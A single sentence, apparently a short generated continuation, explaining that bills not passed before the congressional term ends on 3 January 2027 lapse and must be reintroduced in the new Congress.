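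Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.
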